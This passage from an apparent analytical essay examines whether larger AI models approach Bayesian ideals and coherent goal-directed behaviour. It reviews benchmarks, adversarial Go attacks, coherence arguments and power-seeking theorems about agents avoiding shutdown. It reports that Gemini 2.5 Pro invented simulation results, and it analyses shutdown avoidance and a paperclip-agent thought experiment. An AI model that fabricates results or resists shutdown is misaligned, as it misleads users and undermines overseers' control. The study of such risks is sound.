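Both figures are hard to interpret. The models answered partly at random, and any deviation counted as a violation. If a model is equally likely to answer 0.30 or 0.35, its answers to two identical questions will differ half the time. Averaging many runs would separate this noise from real incoherence. Within one conversation, though, a model can see its earlier answer and easily be coherent by subtracting it from one.

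### Two games with an ideal player

In the next test, a game of 20 Questions, the model has to identify one of 40 animals. It keeps a list of candidates and scores how well each fits all the answers so far. Nobody knows the true probability that a capybara gets a "yes" to "Does it swim?", so the researchers built the ideal from the model's estimates. They asked it about each pair of animal and question separately and multiplied the results.

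Suppose a model assigns each of five answers a probability of 1 for one animal and 0.9 for another. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1 for the first animal and 0.59 for the second, so the ideal probabilities are 63% and 37%. A model that processes all five answers together and rates both animals as a perfect fit would instead give each 50%. The test therefore measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, even if they are inaccurate about the animals.

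The other test, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. It uses five invented worlds, each with eight kinds of protein, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The model must work out which protein it has. The prompt states the prior, how the attributes vary within each kind of protein and how each experiment depends on them. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and Bayes' theorem gives a formula for the answer. In the hard version, attributes influence one another in nonlinear ways, the results are noisy, and no such formula exists. So the Bayesian oracle, the program that supplies the ideal answer, estimates it from 30,000 random samples for each protein.

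Filbry and colleagues measured convergence in behaviour by giving the oracle the same evidence as the model and calculating the KL divergence from the oracle's probabilities to the model's. This measure heavily penalises the model for ruling out a protein that is still possible. To measure convergence in value, they let a second oracle choose its own experiments and compared the final probabilities that it and the model gave to the true protein.

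### Results with and without reasoning and code

The five models tested without reasoning (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B) all diverged from the oracle after a few pieces of evidence in both games. By the end, each gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the oracle did. The newer models often ranked the proteins correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities, while the weaker ones did no better than chance.

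In one small example with four proteins, an experiment's result was 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and almost impossible for the other two. The ideal probabilities were therefore 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation for each protein and matched the ideal probabilities to three decimal places.

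The table includes this example and one from the hard version. The KL values follow from the probabilities that Filbry and colleagues published.

| Problem | Model and resources | Probability of the likeliest protein | Ideal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 64.3% | 96.7% | 0.32 |
| Simple | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0.00 |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 10.2% | 36.0% | 1.1 |
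| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning, told not to simulate | 54.6% | 36.0% | 4.9 |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning and code | 37.2% | 36.0% | 0.001 |

The averages followed the same pattern. With reasoning mode on, the two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 had close to zero divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B also matched the oracle that chose its own experiments at identifying proteins. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors on simple ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes and cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing.

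On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, recognised that it had no exact solution and proposed random sampling. It could not run a simulation but wrote as if it had, and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average value of each attribute and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. Later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, which is why this row has the largest divergence. With a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct sampling program, and its average divergence fell to nearly zero. In the example, that program drew a million samples per protein, compared with the oracle's 30,000, so some of the tiny remaining difference may be the oracle's error.

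In ProteinWorld, then, limited computation does seem to have kept these models from the ideal. But the prompt gives the model the prior and every probability it needs, so a model can do well by recognising a textbook problem and applying the textbook method. It may still fail to notice that it should update its beliefs when nobody has set the problem out. 20 Questions is closer to that situation, but its comparison is less controlled, because the researchers took the non-reasoning models' probabilities from their token probabilities, whereas the reasoning models wrote theirs as numbers. A model that only writes 0 or 1 is perfectly consistent unless it contradicts itself, so the change of format may account for some of the improvement.

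Filbry and colleagues also compared reasoning models playing 20 Questions with and without BED-LLM, a framework that does the Bayesian calculations for them. The models did about as well without the framework, although earlier models had benefited from it.

### Whether models spend computation where it pays

A resource-rational reasoner would spend more computation on a problem only while the expected gain outweighed the resources used. Hu and colleagues, whose puzzle asks which two variables determine an outcome, also recorded the models' accuracy and the length of their reasoning. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was almost always right. When the rule was "exactly one of the two is true" or its opposite, DeepSeek V3, which writes shorter reasoning, became less accurate as variables were added. When V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy soon fell to chance or below.

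R1 wrote more when there were more variables or more trials, and even more for the two difficult rules, so it reasons longer where more reasoning is needed. This doesn't show that it reasons for the right length. To show that, we would need to know how much each extra stretch of reasoning improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may instead write more because it has trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

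The ProteinWorld transcripts contain clearer evidence of waste. The models that Filbry and colleagues inspected kept checking their answers for thousands of tokens after getting them right. If a model is already 99.9% sure of an answer worth a dollar, more checking can gain at most a tenth of a cent. However, the waste is only irrational if the objective penalises computation. If training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise tokens, even endless checking doesn't lower the score. A forecaster who assumes that models economise on computation needs to know whether their training gave them a reason to.

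### When training is the bottleneck

The forecast's second premise is that developers relax the limit that keeps the model from the ideal. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this premise fails. A model acts as a travel agent for one of 624 simulated customers. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one the customer wanted. After five rounds, a Bayesian assistant that starts by treating every set of preferences as equally likely recommends the right flight 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

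Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 37% or 38% and hardly improved between the first round and the fifth. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped meaningfully.

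Qiu and colleagues then trained the models on conversations between customers and the Bayesian assistant, including the assistant's wrong guesses. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always picked the right flight. They also asked the untrained models to state the customer's preferences and used an exact calculation to turn those statements into a recommendation.

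| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with exact calculation | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 53% | 68% |

The training took about an hour per model and added no parameters or inference compute. The trained Gemma scored 76%, so a network of its size can score at least that high. Its resource limits therefore explain at most 5 of the 44 points between its original score and the ideal, and training explains at least 39. For Qwen, training explains at least 31 of the 44 points.

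Exact calculation added about ten points for Gemma and Llama and nothing for Qwen. It helps little when the estimate of what the customer wants is poor. Increasing model size helped Llama and Qwen more than Gemma 2, which gained only three points when its size tripled. But an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 58%, still 17 points below the trained model with 8 billion, and an untrained Qwen model with 32 billion scored 49%, 19 points below the trained model with 7 billion.

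A defender of the forecast could reply that the original models might have been near the optimum for their own objective, which was to predict text and follow instructions, not to recommend flights. This would preserve the premise that they were near an optimum, but the defender would have to give up the prediction. If nothing in the original objective made the models good at inferring preferences, there was no reason to expect more resources to do so. The trained networks might also have lost other abilities to make room for this one. That possibility is less worrying because the training carried over to new tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

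Surprisingly, imitating the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong, works better than learning the right answers, because its guesses are less noisy when the number of examples is limited. If the evidence so far gives three flights probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, each of the three will be the right answer some of the time, while the assistant always recommends the same one. With unlimited data, the two methods should lead to much the same recommendations, because the best guess about a customer's choice depends on the posterior either way.

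Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained Gemma models to find the source of their remaining errors. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on right answers. The researchers used linear probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the customer, then fed those beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose from 69% to 78% for the second model, which had been failing to use some of its information. It rose only from 84% to 86% for the first, which was already using its beliefs almost as well as possible and so would gain more from better beliefs than from better calculation.

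The researchers also overwrote part of each model's internal activity with a pattern representing a different belief. They scored each recommendation on whether it changed when the ideal assistant's would and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77%, and the other scored 52%, which is close to chance. So the estimated beliefs at least partly drive the Bayesian-trained model's choices. The probes may still miss some of what a model represents. If so, its beliefs are better than they appear, and more of the error comes from how it uses them.

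These results and those of Filbry and colleagues are compatible. ProteinWorld specifies what to calculate, and reasoning lets the model do the calculation, whereas in the flight task the model must infer that past choices are evidence. Filbry and colleagues also used newer models trained to reason, and Qiu and colleagues do not establish how such models would perform on the flight task. Inference compute seems to help only once training has taught a model how to use it.

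The flight task also shows that the choice of ideal matters, because getting closer to the Bayesian assistant would have made the models worse at serving people. When real people played the customers, the Bayesian-trained models did better than the assistant they had imitated. The assistant assumes that customers always follow their preferences, so a single careless choice can make it permanently rule out a customer's true preferences.

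### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) found this effect on new tasks designed to produce it, such as counting questions padded with irrelevant details. On standard arithmetic problems, models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The paper also found little effect on tasks that earlier researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them. It counted a decline in accuracy only if the decline exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

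A question of this kind might be: "Ana has a pen and a pencil. There is a 60% chance the pen is blue. How many objects does she have?" The quick answer, two, is right, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to bring in the irrelevant percentage.

A toy model shows when this matters. Suppose a system starts with the right answer 80% of the time. At each step of reasoning, it has a 1% chance of abandoning a right answer and a 0.5% chance of correcting a wrong one. After 100 steps it is right 44% of the time, and its accuracy eventually settles at 33%. If instead it abandons right answers 0.1% of the time and corrects wrong ones 1% of the time, it reaches 87% after 100 steps and settles at 91%. The accuracy that longer reasoning converges to therefore depends on how the system reasons.

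If a model may stop early, allowing it more tokens can't lower its best achievable score, so any decline must come from using the tokens badly. This again suggests that training is the cause, and that a developer could fix the problem without more resources. The tasks were built to find failures, so they don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. Longer reasoning also did no harm on most of the tasks where larger models did worse, so a result about one resource is poor evidence about another.

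### Errors that shrink but don't disappear

GPT-4's habit of favouring common answers is a natural candidate for an error that reasoning should remove, since counting letters takes several steps and the model had been answering at once. McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain the habit with Bayes' theorem. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

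On a task with one right answer, the first factor is zero for every wrong output, so how common an output is shouldn't matter. But a model only estimates that factor, and its estimates for wrong outputs are unlikely to be exactly zero.

Suppose a wrong answer is 50 times as common in text as the right one. If the model's estimate of the first factor is only 20 times higher for the right answer, the wrong answer is still favoured by 2.5 to 1. If working step by step raises that ratio from 20 to 1,000, the right answer gets about 95% of the probability. But a wrong answer that is 10,000 times as common would still be favoured by 10 to 1. More computation should therefore confine the error to rarer and rarer text, but may not remove it.

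The evidence on early reasoning models fits this account. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models overall, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens to produce such answers. The scores are now out of date, but the results suggest that the error shrinks while its cause stays the same. A forecaster would want to test whether this holds for newer models, using text improbable enough to still cause errors.

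Go programs such as KataGo combine a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible moves, and they play far better than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The opponent won by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged, not by being good at Go in general.

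More search made these defeats rarer but did not eliminate them, partly because search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network's evaluations are wrong for a whole class of positions, search helps only when it goes far enough ahead to reach the consequences, and the computation required grows quickly with depth. A program that examines three replies at every turn needs about ten times as much computation to look two moves further.

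Training has not solved the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on the kind of position that causes trouble, training repeatedly against new opponents, and changing the network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

KataGo can play close to ideally on average and still play terribly in these positions, because the average depends on which positions come up. If such a position arises in one ordinary game in a million and always leads to a loss, it lowers KataGo's win rate by at most one in a million, so the weakness would be almost undetectable from its average score in ordinary games. But KataGo would always lose to an opponent that can bring about such a position in every game.

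## From ideal performance to goal-directed behaviour

KataGo's ideal is a player that always makes the best move, so a version closer to the ideal would pursue victory more effectively. But some ideals don't pursue a goal, and a system wouldn't become more goal-directed by approaching such an ideal. Whether a system's ideal pursues a goal depends on how developers trained the system.

### What goal-directedness is

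Goal-directedness is the degree to which we can explain and predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it chooses actions for their contribution to a goal. A good test is how the system responds to obstacles. Suppose a travel assistant finds that the usual flight is full, so it tries a train, and when the trains are on strike it looks for a hire car. We can predict all of this by supposing that it is trying to get the customer to a meeting, whereas a list of its habits would let us predict only that it would try the usual flight.

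Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what it tends to do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system might also know exactly how to win an election and never try to.

Coherent behaviour isn't necessarily goal-directed either. A robot that twitches on the floor, or one that always takes the option labelled "A", can be perfectly coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives both as examples of behaviour that nobody would intuitively call goal-directed.

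A system can be goal-directed without containing an explicit goal. A table that lists the best move for every position in noughts and crosses never loses, and one can predict its moves by assuming it is trying not to lose, even though nothing in the table represents winning or losing. Conversely, a program could store a goal that has no influence on its actions.

### The ideal predictor

The ideal next-token predictor copies people's mistakes, such as miscounting letters, and their disagreements with each other and with themselves.

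Suppose a third of the writers in the training text rank three cities in the order San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose. Another third rank them Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco, and the rest rank them San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley. Each writer is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, two thirds prefer Berkeley to San Jose, and two thirds prefer San Jose to San Francisco. If a user asks about one pair at a time and takes the most likely answer, a perfect predictor's preferences form a cycle. A worse predictor might not reproduce the cycle, so in this case approaching the ideal makes the answers less coherent.

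More context changes the answers. If the prompt shows that the writer prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and Berkeley to San Jose, only the first group fits, and the ideal predictor will say that this writer prefers San Francisco to San Jose. The answers are now coherent, but they reflect the writer's preferences and would change with a different prompt.

Next-token training also doesn't reward a model for steering text. The training text is already written, so the probability a model gives one token can't change which token comes next. The model therefore can't lower its training loss by nudging a text towards clichés to make it more predictable. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay that doubts whether training produces agents with a single fixed goal, similarly argues that if a predictor has a utility function at all, it concerns only the token the predictor is about to output,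 so it is broad but "perfectly shallow".

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* replies that a system without goals can still produce goal-directed plans. In its story, a user asks a very capable text model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something better, it writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code. The user decides not to run the program. If they had, it might have crashed or placed a few unwanted orders. In the worst case, the copies of the model would have noticed that they were badly coordinated, rewritten the program, and grown into a system that single-mindedly pursues paperclips. The model wrote an agent because an agent was an effective answer to the question, not because it wanted paperclips.

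The story is a thought experiment, and its model isn't a pure predictor, because its developers also tuned it to give helpful answers. An ideal predictor writes the plan that the text so far makes likely, which will be an ordinary plan if the likely author is an ordinary person. But the story's main point still holds, because a model has to work out good strategies to predict what a good strategist would write. Anyone can then connect its output to tools and run it in a loop. The combined system may be highly goal-directed even though the network isn't. Its goal comes from the prompt, so a forecaster could expect better predictors to make better components for agents without expecting them to share a goal that persists from one user to the next.

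### The ideal policy

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's actions with a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's policy is its rule for picking actions. The ideal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, where γ is between 0 and 1.

How far ahead the ideal policy plans depends on γ and on the length of the tasks. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. The later reward is worth 3γ² now, which is 0.75 if γ is 0.5 and 2.43 if γ is 0.9. The ideal policy takes the immediate reward in the first case and waits in the second. If a model's task ends once it has written one answer and received one score, the ideal policy gains nothing by influencing what happens afterwards. If the reward depends on the state of a company's accounts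 after a month of work, the ideal policy plans for the whole month.

Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model often penalise it for moving too far from the original predictor. When the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the ideal policy follows Ortega and Braun's rule, with the original predictor as the default, the reward as the utility, and a β that rises as the penalty weakens. Suppose the original model gives an output a probability of 1%, and only that output earns a reward, of 1. The ideal policy produces it 7% of the time if β is 2, 60% if β is 5, and 99.6% if β is 10. As the penalty weakens, the ideal moves from imitating people to maximising reward. More training can therefore bring a model closer to ideal imitation or to ideal reward maximisation, and anyone forecasting goal-directedness has to specify which.

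### Yudkowsky's coherence argument

Some theorists have tried to predict how advanced systems will behave without knowing how developers will train them. The best-known attempt is *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. His first premise is that incoherence leads to dominated behaviour, which leaves an agent worse off than an available alternative in some way it cares about, and better off in none. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose might pay $50 for a taxi on each leg. After three rides, they have spent $150 and are back where they started.

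Yudkowsky's other example uses choices many people actually make. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. But the second choice is the same as a one-in-ten chance of getting to play the first. Suppose someone with these preferences has a switch that determines which gamble they get, and a die roll decides whether they get to play. Before the roll, they pay a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the die lands in their favour, the choice becomes a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back.

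The second premise is that strong, general optimisation removes dominated behaviour that is easy to detect. This doesn't require any decision theory. A programmer will notice the taxi bill, reinforcement learning will favour policies that keep the money, and a capable agent may notice the loss and change its own behaviour.

Perfect coherence would take too much computation, even for advanced agents. For example, suppose an agent estimates the probability that a theorem is true, then the probability that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the second estimate could be higher than the first, although two claims can't be more probable together than one of them alone. Yudkowsky therefore concludes only that people won't be able to predict large, specific failures of coherence. If a failure is simple enough for a person to foresee, the agent can foresee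 it too, and if it matters, it is worth fixing. He then reasons about such an agent as if it were coherent, a further step that he says is implicit in the argument.

He also lists several exceptions:

- An incoherence may cost the agent nothing, so that removing it isn't worth even a little computation.
- A form of training may be strong enough to produce an advanced agent but overlook some kind of incoherence, although the agent would also have to tolerate that incoherence in itself.
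- Some unusual designs may simply escape the argument, and there may be an undiscovered alternative to probability and decision theory that works better.
- Developers might get a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself, in which case nothing has optimised it enough.

Yudkowsky therefore advises developers not to make a safety plan depend on coherence. The circular city preferences of an ideal text predictor seem to fall under the second exception, because next-token training penalises the model for wrong probabilities but not for the taxi fares an agent would waste by acting on those preferences.

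This forecast is more modest than convergence on an ideal. It compares the agent's computing power with that of its observers, and it implies that certain failures will be absent. Someone who accepts it shouldn't plan to control a very capable agent by exploiting inconsistent preferences, for example by repeatedly selling it the same taxi ride. The forecast doesn't tell them what the agent's goals are.

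### Whether coherence excludes anything

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. According to AI Impacts, his objection rests on the claim that one can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour, a point Ortega and colleagues also made. The twitching robot maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to its own sequence of twitches. The taxi passenger may value going round in circles and have paid the $150 to do so. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed, then maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

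*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection. The connection may be that optimisers select for only some features of a history. Developers, for example, reward profits, wins and completed tasks rather than a particular order of twitches. If we describe outcomes only by those features, the taxi loop is wasteful again, and training will tend to remove it.

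This repairs the argument by adding a premise about what developers reward. The premise is plausible, especially for models trained on long tasks with a measurable result, but it does not follow from any coherence theorem. This is compatible with Shah's view that we need a separate reason to expect goal-directed AI, and that plausible reasons exist.

Coherence is also hard to define for behaviour in the real world. If an agent's preferences concern snapshots of the world, then returning to the same snapshot with less money is a loss. But many ordinary goals don't fit into snapshots. A runner who wants to complete a marathon isn't satisfied by taking the metro to the finish line. If preferences instead concern whole histories, Shah's objection applies in full. Also, nobody returns to exactly the same snapshot. The taxi passenger comes back to Berkeley older and with new memories, so someone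 defending their choices can always say that the circumstances had changed. Unusual beliefs could also justify the trip, for example if the passenger expected Berkeley to improve while they were away.

In practice, people ignore irrelevant differences and compare outcomes by features such as location and money. That makes incoherence observable, but choosing the features takes judgement. This is less of a problem for a forecaster than for someone who wants a proof, because a forecaster can choose the features before testing the larger model and forecast coherence with respect to them.

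### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects to the first premise. He examined the theorems that defenders of coherence arguments often cite to show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, and found that none of them shows it. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems do, but they concern degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem also does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

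Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima. If they are indifferent, an extra $100 a year in Oslo should make them prefer Oslo. If they still have no preference, they have a preference gap, which means their preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that there is a good case for revising decision theory to allow for them.

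Gaps seem to make people exploitable. Someone who holds the Oslo job with the extra $100 might swap it for Lima, then swap Lima for Oslo without the $100. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up $100 worse off. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they previously turned down. Having given up Oslo with the extra $100, they refuse Oslo without it and keep Lima. He shows that this rule protects them from every such trap, and that it never makes them act against their preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming and can plan ahead.

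In the discussion below the essay, Shah offered a small theorem: if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can extract money from it by leading it through a circle of swaps, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. An agent that puts a price on every swap also has no gaps in its preferences to begin with. By the end they agreed on most of the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

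The distinction matters for forecasts because an agent with gaps in its ranking of outcomes could be very capable and yet lack some of the motives that people expect of a maximiser. If it had a gap between finishing a task and being switched off first, the prospect of a slightly better result on the task might not give it a reason to resist shutdown. Training might not produce such an agent. The ideal policy for a fixed reward has no gaps, because a reward is a single number and any two numbers can be compared. Gaps seem more likely in a model that falls short of that ideal, or between options that were never compared in training.

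### Some pressure towards coherence

AI Impacts argues for the weaker conclusion that advanced AI systems with something like preferences will be under some pressure to become more coherent, which will usually make them more goal-directed. An agent will change itself in response to this pressure only if, roughly, it can detect the incoherence, the likely losses are large enough to bother with, those losses motivate it to change, and it can alter its own preferences. Developers could also make the agent more coherent themselves.

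Coherence is linked to goal-directedness because a more coherent agent wastes less. Suppose an agent sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for 10 blue balls. It loses 5 blue balls each time it makes both trades. The smallest fix is to settle on one exchange rate, such as 12 blue balls for a red one, which leaves the agent's preferences largely unchanged and makes it better at satisfying them. The agent could also become coherent by coming to value the exact sequence of trades it was going to make anyway, but it is hard to see why that would happen. AI Impacts considers it unlikely for systems that start out caring about things like money, points or clicks.

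This is probably the most defensible version of the argument, but it is hard to use because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may often be too weak to matter. For systems that already have preferences, the argument supports a prediction about the direction of change but gives almost no basis for predicting its speed.

Evolution gives some reason to doubt that selection for performance ends in agents with a single goal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* notes that natural selection favoured reproductive success, yet it produced animals that value friendship, play and safety for their own sake and in ways that depend on the situation. People are the most capable products of that process, and they don't seem to maximise one fixed utility function. The essay calls its claims low-confidence speculation. A commenter on it suggests a compromise that fits the pressure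 AI Impacts describes, in which agents gradually stop their motives from undermining one another but never merge them into a single goal, because merging them would go against what they already care about.

### What most rewards favour

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing which goals it has, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an agent is usually more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists and still has that goal. The thesis is more useful for predicting more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

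Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. Power is the ability to achieve many different goals, so they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

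Here V* is the highest discounted total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. Suppose the rewards of different states are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can choose among three states to stay in, its power is 3/4.

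Turner and colleagues' main theorems describe what optimal policies do for most reward functions. Here "most" means most of the reward functions produced by reassigning one function's values to the states in every possible way. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six orders, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four. With 100 final outcomes, all with different values, shutdown would be the best in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid any final state from which they can't reach the others, which in many environments includes shutdown.

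The theorem requires an optimal policy, a finite, fully observable environment, and certain symmetries between the options. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about the long run. When γ is 0, an agent cares only about the next state, and two actions that each lead to a single state are best equally often, however much freedom either would bring later. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem concerns power over an environment, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when optimal policies disempower other agents.

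If a more capable system is close to optimal for a long-run reward, and a forecaster knows nothing about that reward, the theorem supports a guess that the system will avoid shutdown. But developers don't choose rewards by randomly ordering reward values. If 99% of the possible orders favour survival and a developer deliberately picks one of the rest, the 99% is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to find. "Close to optimal" is also ambiguous, because a system could nearly match the ideal score while accepting shutdown wherever that reduces its reward only slightly.

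### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The larger gap is between optimal policies and trained ones. Turner himself pointed this out in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) summarises the essay as arguing that reward changes a network's weights and so shapes how it generalises. This doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training.

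Suppose a developer trains an agent in mazes where the exit is always behind a green door, and rewards it for leaving. An agent that heads for exits, one that heads for green doors and one that seeks reward itself could all get perfect scores. In a maze with a green cupboard and a grey exit, they would behave differently. Training on more varied mazes would separate the first two, but motives that earn full reward in every training maze can always differ in some other situation. The objection therefore undermines the inference from an agent's score to what it is trying to do, but not the forecast that a better-trained agent will get closer to the ideal score on tasks like those in training.

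Turner and Tadepalli responded by dropping the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training process whose setting is the reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings favour the first set, some rearrangement of them favours the second. If there are always n distinct rearrangements of this kind, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour the second set as favour the first. They illustrate this with several ways for Pac-Man to choose between death, the cherry and the apple.

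| How Pac-Man chooses | Settings that make death likelier than survival | Retargetable from death to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Picks one of the three outcomes at random | none | Yes |
| Dies if a number from 1 to 6 is 1, otherwise survives | 1 of 6 | Yes |
| Always dies | all | No |

They apply the same reasoning to the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with five possible first actions, one of which is moving down. If an agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down.

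The result is far more general than the theorem about optimal policies, but we can infer less from it about goals. A Pac-Man that picks at random satisfies the condition and usually survives, yet it would do nothing to get round an obstacle to its survival. Retargetability predicts which outcomes are common across many possible settings, but it doesn't establish that any particular system plans to bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli argue that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because developers can direct a useful method at many tasks. They describe the step from there to AI that takes power from people as speculation. If developers try many rewards without understanding their effects, a forecaster could use the result to expect more than half of the resulting systems to keep their options open.

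Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to individual trained agents in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that training gives an agent one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either accept or avoid it. In the maze example, the training rewards don't determine how much the agent values rooms it has never seen. Many of the goals that fit those rewards place a high value on at least one new room, which the agent can't reach if it shuts down.

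This theorem comes closest to predicting how a particular system will behave, because it allows for what training has ruled out and doesn't assume that the agent pursues reward. But it treats the learned goal almost as a random draw from the goals that fit the training, whereas real training may strongly favour some of them. It also assumes that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it competently in new situations. Someone with evidence of that can use the theorem to predict what a more capable agent will do about shutdown. That assumption may be false for a model that mainly imitates text, or one that follows habits which happened to earn reward.

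## Measurements of coherence and goal pursuit in larger models

Researchers have used three kinds of measurement to look for signs that trained models pursue goals competently. They have checked whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, whether it makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task, and how fully it uses its abilities on an assigned goal. The results are mixed.

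### Choices between outcomes

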